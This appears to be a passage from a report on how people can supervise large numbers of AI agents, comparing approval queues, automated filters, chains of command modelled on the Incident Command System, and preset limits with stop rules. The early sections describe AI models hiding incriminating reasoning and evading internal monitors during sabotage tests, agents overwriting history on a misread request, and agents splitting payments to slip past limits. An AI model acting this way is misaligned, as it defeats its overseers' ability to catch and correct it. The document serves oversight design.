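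Auto mode avoids most of this review time because it returns false alarms to the agent. A mistaken block typically leads to one retry, and the user may never notice. Software that handles its own false alarms can therefore be more cautious than software that sends each one to a person. When a task has no safer route, however, the agent will either give up or reach the limit of three blocks.

In the running example, the reviewer sees about one dangerous request every two hours, along with ten harmless ones. At 20% load, the reviewer could handle more. The firm could lower the threshold until the reviewer received 24 requests an hour, raising the load to 80% and the mean wait to eight minutes. If the filter then caught 95% of dangerous requests, one would get past the filter every 33 hours instead of every 17. But the reviewer would have to spot each dangerous request among about 41 harmless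 ones.

### Shared blind spots

All these figures are based on the assumption that the filter's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Critics doubt this because the filter and the agent are often similar language models, sometimes from the same company. A situation that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Auto mode's misses give some support to this objection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The agent had presumably interpreted the request the same way. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

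Shared mistakes also limit what a second filter can add. Suppose the firm with 120 agents installs another filter that misses one dangerous request in ten. A dangerous request then gets past both filters about once a week if their mistakes are independent, but still every 17 hours if their mistakes are identical.

Outside testers can find mistakes that the developer overlooked. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones its classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed its attacks to fool the classifier, so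 7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has a different weakness, because the agent may not write down what it is thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall, so the model may misbehave less but be harder to catch when it does.

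The news site Transformer pointed out that much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on models having to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. It quoted OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, who said the ability to monitor a model's reasoning has "no good substitute now."

Auto mode is less exposed to this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that conceals its intentions can still trip a rule when it tries to delete a database. But auto mode would probably let through a series of actions that each looked harmless, even if the agent's reasoning revealed their purpose. A firm worried about shared blind spots would therefore gain more from combining the two methods than from running a second copy of either.

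### Gaps in coverage

Automated screening can catch problems only in the activity it covers. Until August, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs and other uses of its models with tools. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for its internal coding agents.

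Such gaps can matter more than the filter's accuracy. If the filter in the running example checked only 75% of requests, and dangerous requests were equally common among the rest, one would get past every five hours instead of every 17. Even if the filter caught every dangerous request it checked, one would still get past about every seven hours.

Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that a three-week test by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Constantin notes that the evaluators have not checked this.

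A firm will learn little about how much its filter misses by reading a sample of the requests the filter allowed. In the running example, only about one allowed request in 1,900 is dangerous. A reviewer who used some of the spare time to read six allowed requests an hour, day and night, would find a dangerous one about once every 13 days. Replaying past incidents and planting test cases would give an answer much sooner, but only for the kinds of danger the firm already knows about or can imagine.

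## The case for a tiered chain of command

Screening reduces the number of requests that reach a person, but someone still has to decide who receives the rest and what happens when a request exceeds that person's authority. In a tiered chain of command, each reviewer settles the requests within their authority and passes the others to the level above. A single incident commander at the top is in charge of the emergency response. American fire services have developed this arrangement since the 1970s under a set of rules called the Incident Command System.

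A tiered chain of command keeps the person at the top free for the few decisions that need them. Suppose the firm divides its 120 agents among five first-line reviewers, each with 24 agents and a load of 80%. If the reviewers pass up 10% of the requests, 12 an hour reach the commander. At three minutes per request, the commander's load is 60% and the mean wait is 4.5 minutes. Without the reviewers, all 120 requests an hour would go to the commander.

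The chain doesn't save any work overall. The firm still needs the five reviewers it would need to approve every action, plus a commander, and two people now read every request that goes up. A request that goes to the top takes 17.5 minutes on average: eight waiting for a reviewer, two with the reviewer, 4.5 waiting for the commander, and three with the commander. A system with Besanson's ten-minute limit would usually have denied the request before the commander saw it. A firm that uses tiers needs a longer limit for requests that go up, or a direct route to the commander for urgent ones.

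### The California fires of 1970

Seventeen major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California in the 13 days from 22 September 1970, destroying nearly 700 structures and killing 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) describes the cooperation between the fire services as sound, but nobody had an up-to-date picture of the whole region, so chiefs couldn't set sensible priorities for scarce crews and engines. Heavy traffic clogged the radio channels, and agencies used different names for the same things.

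Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, adds that fire engines from the north of the state passed engines from the south on the motorway, each heading to a fire hundreds of miles from home. Every agency already had its own tiered chain of command, but information moved up and down within each agency and rarely between them, so tiers alone were not enough to coordinate the response.

The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the problems with how such fires were managed in the early 1970s. One was that "too many people reported to one supervisor". It also lists unclear lines of authority, unreliable information and incompatible radios, and calls unclear or missing objectives probably the worst problem. The designers had to fix these problems as well as the overloading of supervisors.

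Congress responded by funding research, at first mainly to improve aerial detection and mapping of fires. The researchers and the fire agencies soon concluded that better maps would achieve little unless the agencies could plan and act on them together. The resulting programme, FIRESCOPE, brought together the Forest Service and six state and local agencies. It produced the Incident Command System for running a single incident, and a separate coordination system for allocating crews among several incidents.

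This took most of a decade. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and ran limited field tests. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the system in 1978 and the state forestry department in 1980. Even then, Chase admits, the partners had not agreed on important details such as the communications layout. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government required state and local responders to adopt the system as a condition of federal funding, so it spread to police forces, hospitals and many other organizations that had never fought wildfires.

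### Rules that keep work away from the commander

Under unity of command, each person reports to only one supervisor. *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a course text from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), says the purpose is to avoid confusion from conflicting instructions. The rule also means that each person has one obvious person to take questions to, usually someone other than the commander.

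Unity of command means longer waits for the firm with 120 agents. If each agent answers to one reviewer, the firm gives up the shared queue, and the wait is about eight minutes instead of one. A commander could recover some of the lost time by moving a few agents from a busy reviewer to an idle one, much as FEMA lets an overstretched supervisor's subordinates move to someone else. Each agent would still have one supervisor at any moment.

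The next rule concerns span of control. FEMA says the optimal ratio is one supervisor to five subordinates, but calls this "only a guideline" and says that effective management often needs a different ratio, depending on the task, the hazards and the distances. The guideline is about supervising people, so it can't show whether one reviewer can look after 24 agents, but it does fit the level above, where five reviewers report to one commander.

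When a supervisor has too many subordinates, the organisation adds a layer. FEMA's *The Incident Command System* (2006) gives the example of an operations chief who supervises four units. When two more arrive, the chief divides the six between two branches, each with its own director, and now supervises only the two directors. The organisation removes layers it no longer needs, which matters because every layer a request passes through adds a wait.

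Section chiefs divide the work by subject. The operations chief directs the crews, the planning chief gathers information and drafts the plan, the logistics chief finds supplies, and the finance chief tracks the costs. Logistics therefore handles a crew's need for more hoses, and the commander may never hear of it. A firm could do the same with its agents by sending access requests to a security specialist and unusual refunds to someone in finance. These specialists are likely to decide faster and better than a general reviewer.

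The US Forest Service notes that a safety officer can stop an unsafe act without asking the commander. This may be the most useful rule to copy. A firm could let any first-line reviewer stop an agent immediately, so that nobody has to seek higher approval while damage is under way. Restarting the agent would require the commander's agreement.

The commander prevents other questions by answering them in advance. Every incident has an action plan that sets objectives for the coming period, often a shift. The commander signs it, and supervisors choose how to meet the objectives in their own area. A plan for agents might specify that, until six o'clock, keeping the website up takes priority over finishing a data migration. If the agents doing those two tasks needed the same server, their reviewer would know which one should get it.

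Finally, crews are not allowed to turn up uninvited. FEMA warns that unrequested resources can overburden the commander, who has to find them work and track them. Agents that create more agents pose the same problem, and the copying limits in Blycha and colleagues' design amount to a similar rule.

### Rules that settle who commands

Some parts of the system do little to reduce the commander's workload and may add to it. They exist so that somebody is always in command and everyone knows who it is.

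Most incidents have a single commander. The commander may have a deputy, who must be equally qualified and ready to take over at any time. In a firm whose agents run day and night, a deputy can make decisions while the commander sleeps.

If nobody fills a position, the next level up does its work. A commander without a planning chief, for example, does the planning. This ensures that someone is responsible for every function, and it lets a crew manage a small fire with fewer people. However, it can quickly overload the person at the top. Suppose one of the five reviewers goes home sick, and the commander takes over that reviewer's 24 agents while still handling the usual escalations from the other four reviewers. The commander's load rises from 60% to about 130%. The firm would do better to keep a spare reviewer on call or pause the 24 agents.

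Command also has to change hands as incidents drag on or grow. FEMA says the transfer should always include a briefing for the incoming commander, and that everyone on the incident should be told. Cole describes a transfer that went wrong because a fire chief gave orders as an "advisor" for an hour and a half before formally taking command. During that time, the crews in effect had two commanders. In an agent operation, the briefing would need to cover pending requests, paused agents, and any temporary permissions the outgoing commander had granted.

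When several agencies have legal authority over an incident, their representatives can form a unified command and do the commander's job together. Each agency keeps its own authority and responsibility. This lets organisations settle disputes between them, but it probably takes more of their leaders' time than a single commander would. It could be useful when one company's AI agent damages a customer's systems, since neither company can give orders to the other's staff.

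Area command deals with several incidents at once, especially when they compete for the same resources. The area commander sets priorities among the incidents and allocates scarce resources, but does not run any of them. Each incident commander reports to the area commander, who answers to the heads of the agencies. FEMA advises against putting an area command in the same place as any one incident's command post, because people might confuse the two. The arrangement relieves incident commanders of decisions they can't make well because each sees only one incident, such as which fire most needs the last helicopter.

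### How software companies adapted the system

Software companies have borrowed much of this for handling outages. Brent Chapman, who led incident management at the messaging company Slack, describes how in *Area Command* (2026) and related articles from Chapman's consulting practice, Great Circle. Slack had a few thousand engineers and often had half a dozen incidents open on an ordinary weekday, each with its own commander, responders and chat channel. Most of these incidents did not affect one another.

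As an incident grows, the commander's attention suffers first, because the commander has to guide the technical investigation while executives and customer staff keep asking for news. Chapman recommends appointing a tech lead to take over the investigation while the commander deals with everyone outside it.

When more than roughly eight to ten responders are active, even two leaders can't follow everyone. The response then splits into workstreams, small teams that each have a leader and their own channel. Each workstream is named for its aim, such as stopping the data corruption, rather than for a department, since a complex failure rarely belongs to only one. The tech lead coordinates the workstream leaders instead of the engineers. As in the fire service, workstreams disband once they have done their job.

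Experienced engineers tend to split up like this anyway. Chapman observes that when the main channel gets too busy, they move to private messages to work undisturbed, but the commander may not know that these groups exist, and a discovery in one may never reach another. The formal version keeps the small groups and requires them to post important findings in the main channel.

Slack used area command about twice a year, usually because of the pipeline that installs new code. Some repairs were so risky that they needed the pipeline to themselves for a couple of hours. Chapman gives an example in which three incidents each have a fix ready. One is causing errors for customers, another has cut off a business partner, and the third is a growing backlog that will hurt customers within hours. Two commanders can usually agree on an order, but three will each argue for their own incident, and no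 single commander knows the contracts, the state of the partnership and how fast the backlog is growing.

Slack treated the area command as a separate incident, with its own number, channel and commander. The commander or a liaison from each of the conflicting incidents joined it, but never the tech lead, who had to stay focused on the repair. The area commander decided the order or laid out the choice for executives, and typically stood down after about an hour, often long before the incidents were over.

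Two activations a year is a low rate for a company with several incidents a day. It suggests that a top tier can be small and temporary if the people below it can settle most conflicts themselves. But this is one practitioner's account of one company, and the practitioner sells advice on the subject. The people below the top tier were also experienced engineers who could talk to one another. Agents that compete for the pipeline might also negotiate, but a firm would have to check that they weren't just agreeing on the order that suited the more persistent agent.

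### Does it only work among people who know one another?

Disaster researchers have long doubted that a chain of command suits large disasters. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, Quarantelli (1994) argues against command and control, in which orders flow down from a central authority. A disaster draws in far more organisations than planners expect. Researchers counted 346 at a 1990 fire near Nanticoke, Canada. Each organisation has its own lines of authority and has to make decisions at the same time as the others, so no central authority can direct them all. "The problem is one of coordination, not control," Quarantelli concludes, adding that it is mostly planners who worry about who is in charge.

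Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes made similar criticisms of the Incident Command System itself in 1990. In the passages that Cole quotes, they argue that it integrates relief agencies poorly and is not receptive to volunteers, and they call transfers of command "blueprints for the loss of information and effective management." They also found that some fire departments had adopted little more than the name, which they used to mean only that somebody was in charge of the site.

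Buck, Trainor and Aguirre reached a more favourable but conditional verdict in a later study, *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, which drew on nine disasters in which federal search and rescue teams took part. They called the system a partial solution that works best when its users belong to a community, when the demands are routine for them, and when few new groups and improvised arrangements emerge. They expected the national policy of using it for every kind of disaster to fall short.

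The system's own users see roughly the same pattern. Cole surveyed senior members of California's major incident teams, who had used it for nearly 18 years on average, and 122 of the 206 replied. They rated 16 features from 1 to 10, including these:

| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predefined hierarchy | 8.80 |
| Uniform terminology | 8.73 |
| Span of control | 8.42 |
| Delegation of authority | 8.06 |
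| Transfer of command between levels of government | 7.50 |
| Working with agencies outside the fire service | 6.84 |
| Working with non-government organisations | 6.27 |

The high scores are weak evidence, because the respondents had spent their careers in the system and Cole was a chief officer in a department that helped create it. The order of the scores is more informative. Agreement on who may change the system's rules scored lowest, at 6.23, but dealings with outsiders, where the critics expect trouble, also scored near the bottom.

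Defenders reply that the system is flexible and that critics are wrong to see it as a rigid pyramid. Field research inside a fire department supports them. During an incident, officers changed the structure, moved people between posts and shifted authority from one person to another. They could follow prepared routines for the predictable parts of a fire and improvise when something unexpected happened. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* likewise describes the system as a blend of hierarchy and network.

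This answers the charge of rigidity, but it doesn't settle whether strangers can use the system together. Firefighters in one department train together, share a vocabulary and know what to expect of one another. These are the conditions under which Buck and colleagues say the system works. The two sides are largely describing different events, such as a burning building in a city with a good fire department and a hurricane that brings together hundreds of organisations.

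Some of the failures may also come from copying the system badly. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) traces how successive versions merged and simplified positions in the original Californian design. The national version lost some of the tasks needed for long and complex incidents, particularly long-range planning and getting information out. A firm that copies only the organisation chart could lose necessary tasks in the same way.

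### Which parts suit AI agents

A company that runs its own agents meets the critics' conditions better than a disaster zone does. Its reviewers and commander are colleagues who can train together, and most of the requests are routine. Software can also enforce rules that people forget under stress, such as having each agent take instructions from only one reviewer and telling the whole team immediately when the commander changes. This is an argument by analogy, though, because the evidence on the system comes from human responders.

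The analogy is weakest where the chain depends on the judgement of those at the bottom. A fire crew's captain decides what is worth reporting, and over the years a chief learns whose worries to take seriously. An AI agent may ask about trivia and stay silent about a real danger. Its reviewer can't rely on past experience with the agent to correct for this, because the next software update may change how it behaves.

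Fire services divide the ground among supervisors partly because a problem in one area is mostly local. Agents tend to fail together, and when they do, each of the five reviewers sees what looks like a local fault among their own 24 agents. Chapman describes the same problem among human teams, where experts from six teams each report that their own service is healthy while customers still can't pay. Someone has to combine these partial views, a job done by the planning section in the fire service and the tech lead at a software company. A firm with agents needs someone to look across all five queues, probably not the commander, who has 12 decisions an hour to make.

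Backlogs can also grow quickly. If requests double to 240 an hour, each of the five reviewers receives 48 an hour but can clear only 30, so each backlog grows by 18 an hour. After four hours, the reviewers are together 360 requests behind.

The commander would barely notice the flood of requests. Reviewers working at full capacity clear 150 requests an hour between them and pass up 15, compared with 12 before. The commander's load rises from 60% to 75% and the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to nine, which could pass for ordinary busy periods. The chain protects the commander from the flood but also hides it, so commanders need to see the length and age of the queues below them as well as the requests that reach them.

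Following the rules for a growing incident, the firm could add five reviewers, for a total of ten. They would pass up 24 requests an hour, a load of 120% for the commander, so the firm would also need two team leaders, each overseeing five of the reviewers. If the team leaders pass up 10% of what they receive, the commander's load would fall to 12%. The firm would then have 13 people on duty, and a request that reaches the commander would take about 21 minutes.

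A fire service can expand this way because crews arrive over hours and bring their own officers. Extra agents start within minutes and come without reviewers, so the firm has to hold some of them back until additional reviewers have logged in and been briefed. Otherwise, the backlog will grow faster than the review team.

The commander's workload depends even more on the share of requests that reviewers escalate. At the original 120 requests an hour, the commander reaches 100% load if the five reviewers escalate one request in six instead of one in ten. The share could easily rise that far if the firm blames reviewers for bad approvals but never for escalating. Each level therefore needs explicit authority, for example to approve refunds up to a certain amount, and the commander should send back requests that a reviewer could have settled.

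The requests that reach the top will be the strangest ones, and the commander may be poorly prepared for them. Chapman applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to engineers, who lose their knowledge of how systems behave as AI tools take over tuning and troubleshooting. In Chapman's example, software that adds servers when demand rises can start so many that they overwhelm the database, and the engineers who have to fix this may not have thought about the problem in years.

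Commanders can keep some of that knowledge through practice. For years, Google's reliability engineers have used the last ten minutes of a weekly meeting to act out a disaster, an exercise they call the Wheel of Misfortune. Chapman recommends that other companies do something similar. A firm with agents could use old escalations, with a reviewer playing the agent and revealing only what the agent reported at the time. The commander would have to decide from that information.

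## The case for letting agents decide and stop within preset limits

In a chain of command, a person still answers every request, though rarely the person at the top. The fourth design removes most requests by letting agents act without asking, within limits that people set in advance. An agent contacts a person only when it reaches a limit or meets something the limits don't cover.

Whoever is closest to the work often notices trouble first and has the least time to ask about it. The case for letting agents decide for themselves is strongest when the decision is to stop, because a needless stop usually wastes some work, while continuing in error can do far more damage.

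Suppose preset limits cut the requests in the running example from one per agent every hour to one every ten hours. The 120 agents then raise 12 requests an hour, which take 24 minutes to review. One reviewer can handle these at 40% load, with a mean wait of about 80 seconds, whereas five reviewers were needed when every action needed approval. The agents still take the other 108 actions each hour, but nobody reviews them beforehand.

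### Commander's intent

Armies have long delegated this way because a commander can't direct every unit once fighting starts. In 2012 the U.S. Army defined its approach, mission command, as the use of "mission orders to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. A unit that knows it is holding a bridge to keep the enemy from crossing the river can move to a ford if the enemy turns up there instead, while a unit told only to hold the bridge will probably stay there.

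The reason, according to The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, is that leaders on the spot often understand a battle better than their superiors do, and plans rarely foresee every blocked route or shortage of supplies.

Commanders also draw up a short list of facts that they must hear at once, known in the US military as commander's critical information requirements. The list covers the enemy, the surroundings and the commander's own forces. Everything else can wait for routine reports. A firm's list for its agents might have four entries: customer data has left the company, the agents have spent 80% of the day's budget, two agents keep undoing each other's work, and an agent has stopped halfway through a task that can't be left unfinished. A list like this reduces the number of urgent reports, but it may omit something important that the commander didn't foresee.

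The Army has had trouble living up to its own doctrine. General Townsend, quoted by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed so much from theory. The Army has since revised the doctrine. According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the newer manual brings back the term "command and control" and treats mission command as the Army's way of doing it. The manual's seven principles include competence, trust and shared understanding.

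Shared understanding is hard to establish with an AI agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that human subordinates learn what a manager cares about through training, shared experience and conversation. The manager can also ask subordinates whether they understand why something matters. None of this works reliably with an agent, so a firm has to write down far more of its purpose than an officer would.

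### Letting the person who knows most decide

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. During routine work, these organisations followed the normal hierarchy, but when the work became fast or dangerous, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw something wrong on the deck could halt landings without asking an officer.

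The researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell how much of the safety came from moving decisions to whoever knew most. Carrier crews also train together constantly, which could explain some of it. It also isn't obvious who is best informed when one of the candidates is an AI agent. An agent may have processed every line of a customer's file, but the file may not mention that the customer is suing the company.

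### Why Piper Alpha's neighbours went on pumping

The Piper Alpha disaster shows what can happen when people wait for permission to stop. Occidental Petroleum operated the platform, which produced oil and gas in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the night shift probably tried to restart a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Leaking fuel exploded at about 22.00, and the fires that followed killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

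Two neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore as Piper Alpha. A valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so some of their oil flowed back onto the burning platform. Macleod and Richardson report in *Piper Alpha* that Tartan began to shut down oil production only at about 22.40, and Claymore at about 23.00.

The delay was partly because the explosion had cut communications with Piper Alpha. But Claymore's manager also chose to wait for permission from Occidental's emergency centre on shore, according to Steve Rae, a survivor who spoke at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). Vielvoye (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the managers of both platforms ill prepared for an emergency on Piper Alpha.

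An earlier shutdown might not have saved the platform. Macleod and Richardson think releasing the pressure in the gas pipelines sooner would almost certainly have made no difference, because the pipelines held too much gas. Stopping the oil sooner probably would have helped, since it fed a fire that was heating those pipelines. But the first gas pipeline burst at about 22.20, and after that Piper Alpha could not be saved. The neighbours had at most twenty minutes and little information, and a discussion with the shore could easily have taken all of that time. They would have had a better chance if they had agreed a rule beforehand, such as to stop sending oil after any distress call from Piper Alpha.

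Men also died waiting on Piper Alpha itself. Rae said that at least 84 men waited in the accommodation block for instructions. The public address system had failed, and the platform's manager gave no orders. The written procedure sent everyone to the lifeboats, but fire blocked the way. Rae said the survivors lived because they ignored the procedure and jumped. According to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990), Cullen thought far fewer might have died if someone had told the men to get out any way they could.

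The disaster also shows how preset rules can fail. The men had an instruction for an emergency, but they couldn't follow it because the lifeboats were out of reach. A rule for an agent therefore needs a stated purpose, which can guide the agent when the prescribed step is impossible.

### From the Cullen Inquiry to stop-work authority

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. One required each operator to have and regularly review a procedure for shutting down production when a connected platform has an emergency. Operators also had to submit a safety case, a document showing that they had identified the major hazards and could control them. Most of the new regulations were to set goals and leave the methods to the operators, much as a commander's intent does.

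US offshore rules deal more directly with who may stop work. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists stop-work authority and ultimate work authority among the required parts of an operator's safety programme. As worded in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, the rules give all personnel the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

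Restarting work is harder than stopping it because, according to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, the person with ultimate work authority must first determine that the danger has passed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

A right to stop doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found that stopping depends on procedures, technology and social pressure as well as a worker's willingness. A speaker in the National Academies' *Important Messages and Potential Next Steps* (2018) said that stop-work authority works well as long as people can use it. A firm could create a similar pressure on agents, even though they don't fear for their jobs, by choosing or training them purely on how many tasks they finish.

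### Writing the limits

Baum and colleagues call the written limits a "normative agenda". It contains the agent's purposes, the boundaries of what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. For an agent that handles refunds, a firm might write:

- Settle valid complaints quickly, but never guess at what a customer is owed.
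- Read orders, write to customers and send refunds to the original payment card. Do not change anyone's bank details.
- Refund up to €200 at a time, and no more than €5,000 an hour across all 120 agents.
- Do the reversible steps first, so check the order and prepare the refund before sending any money.
- Stop if the records contradict each other, if a customer's message contains instructions meant for the agent, or if the payment log is unavailable.
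- If nobody answers a request within ten minutes, leave the refund unpaid and tell the customer that it will be late.

Without a shared budget, the agents could pay out large sums while each stayed within its individual limit. If each of the 108 unreviewed actions an hour were a €200 refund, the total would be €21,600 an hour, or more than half a million euros a day. The shared budget caps the daily total at €120,000.

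When an agent should have to stop depends on the cost of a needless stop compared with the cost of an unnoticed fault. If a needless stop wastes €50 of work and an unnoticed fault would cost €50,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above one in 1,000, assuming that stopping prevents the whole loss. Designers should not expect an agent to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, so it is safer to require a stop under conditions that the agent or other software can observe, such as a missing log.

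Many firms will want an option between letting agents act freely and requiring approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds a middle tier in which medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator gets a notification. These notifications can take up much of a reviewer's time. If each of the 108 unreviewed actions an hour produced a notification that took 20 seconds to read, reading them would take 36 minutes and put the reviewer back at 100% load.

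### When nobody answers

Even at 40% load, about 5% of requests would have no ruling after ten minutes, by the same queueing formula as before. That is about 14 a day if the agents run day and night, so a safe default is a routine part of the system. The main options suit different tasks:

| Default | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The task can be late, such as a monthly report | The problem is getting worse, or other agents need a file this one has locked |
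| Abandon the task | The agent has not yet changed anything | The work is half finished |
| Undo | The agent has a tested backup | Someone has already relied on the change |
| Ask someone else | The decision is urgent and needs a person | The second person knows less or is also overloaded |

AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or using a safe default, and a firm can do the first and then the second. Suppose the first reviewer has six minutes to respond and a backup has the remaining four. The backup would receive about two requests an hour, and the number that expire would fall from 14 a day to about seven, provided the backup is usually free. The agent would undo or abandon those seven.

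Stopping can be dangerous. For example, an agent replacing the password for a payment system might stop after changing it on the server but before changing it in the shops' tills. No shop could then take a card payment. Finishing the job or restoring the old password would be safer.

Larken (1995), a retired rear admiral who trained platform managers, writes in *Practical Emergency Management* that the oil industry normally responds to serious trouble by shutting down the plant and making it safe, and that much of the shutdown is automated. Engineers have designed the plant with a safe state to go to. Few office tasks have one, so a firm needs to mark the points at which an agent can safely stop. Between those points, the agent should either continue to the next one or return to the previous one.

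A default that protects against one danger can expose people to another. Piper Alpha's pumps could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. Macleod and Richardson explain that the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the sea, so that a sudden start couldn't suck a diver towards an inlet. Divers worked so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. On the night of the disaster, smoke and fire kept everyone from reaching the pumps, and the platform's own system put no water on the flames.

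The pumps endangered divers only within about five metres of an inlet. Other platforms switched the pumps to manual only while divers were that close. A firm that turns off an automatic safeguard so that an agent can work should likewise do so only while the work requires it, and have software turn the safeguard back on when the job ends.

A duty to stop can overload the reviewer as well. If the payment log fails and all 120 agents stop and ask what to do, they create four hours of review work. The reviewer has only 36 spare minutes an hour, so the work takes six hours and 40 minutes unless the software groups the stops into one problem. Whatever the agents do by default while they wait has to be safe for at least that long.

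### Enforcing limits outside the agent

An agent may misjudge whether it is within its limits. It might split a €600 refund into three payments of €200 and treat each as permitted, or take a customer's angry email as proof that the complaint is valid. Agents don't always ask when they should, and this design gives them fewer occasions to ask and more freedom to act on a mistake.

The usual reply is that the agent doesn't have to judge its own limits, because separate software can enforce them, as Blycha and colleagues' interlock does. AWS places this check at the gateway between the agent and its tools. Baum and colleagues call this external containment and include in it limits on network access, monitors that trigger an alarm, and sealed-off environments where an agent can do little harm. A payment system that caps payments to a customer at €200 a day will block the split refund regardless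 of the agent's assessment.

This is a good reply for anything software can count or look up, such as amounts, recipients and deletions. It is much weaker for limits that need judgement. No gateway can determine whether a complaint is valid, and a duty to stop "if something seems wrong" depends on the agent's sense of what is wrong. For those limits, Baum and colleagues rely partly on alignment, meaning developers train the agent to respond to the right reasons.

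An agent can do harm without breaking any limit. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students, and the professor would be appalled to learn this. The professor could limit how many students the agent turns away, but would have to think of the problem first.

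Baum and colleagues therefore want people to test draft limits on simulated work, inspect what the agents did, and revise the limits repeatedly. The reviewer in the running example has time for this, and could spend another 24 minutes an hour reading 12 of the 108 unreviewed actions while staying at 80% load. If a badly written limit were spoiling one action in 100, the reviewer would find one about every eight hours. Reading single actions wouldn't reveal the professor's problem, though, because each refusal looks fine alone. Someone would have to compare the totals for students, journalists and colleagues.

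Much of the risk has moved from the reviewer's individual decisions to the limits. A careless approval lets through one bad action or plan, but if someone types €2,000 instead of €200 into the refund limit, all 120 agents can overpay until somebody notices. The people who write the limits must also do so before they know what will happen, though they usually have more time to think than a reviewer with a queue.

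Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the limits must answer for what the agent does within them, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral claim and doesn't settle who pays for the damage, but it gives the firm a reason to record who set each limit, why, and when they last checked it.

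## How many agents can one person supervise?

In the running example, one reviewer supervises 24 agents if every action needs approval, and all 120 if the agents work within preset limits. Both numbers come from invented figures for how often an agent asks and how long the reviewer takes to answer. If people had a natural limit on how many subordinates they can supervise, both numbers might be unworkable in practice. Soldiers and management theorists spent much of the twentieth century looking for such a limit.

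### The rule of three to six

The British general Sir Ian Hamilton proposed in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921) that an average mind can effectively direct between three and six others. He wanted groups of about three near the top of an army and about six near the bottom. He based the rule on experience of command and offered no measurements. FEMA's guideline of one supervisor to five subordinates falls in the same range.

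In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas gave the rule a mathematical basis by counting relationships instead of people. A supervisor with n subordinates has this many to think about:

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas counted 100 relationships for a supervisor with five subordinates. Five are between the supervisor and each subordinate. Another 20 are among the subordinates, because he counted A's dealings with B separately from B's dealings with A. The other 75 are between the supervisor and groups of two or more subordinates, with each possible group counted once for every member who might take the lead in it. A sixth subordinate raises the total to 222, and with ten it reaches 5,210.

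The formula counts possible relationships, and it gives those with daily contact the same weight as those with none. It also leaves out how long each interaction takes, so it can't show how busy the supervisor is. For a reviewer with 24 agents, it gives just over 201 million relationships, which would take more than six years at one second each, but in the running example the same reviewer needs 48 minutes an hour for reviews.

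The formula does draw attention to how subordinates affect one another. Lyndall Urwick, who did much to popularise a limit of five or six, applied it only to subordinates "whose work interlocks". Twenty-four agents that each answer a different customer hardly affect one another. If the same 24 agents edit one program, any of 276 pairs could make conflicting changes, and someone has to notice the conflicts. A reviewer can probably supervise far fewer agents when they share a program, even if each agent asks just as many questions.

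### What narrow spans cost

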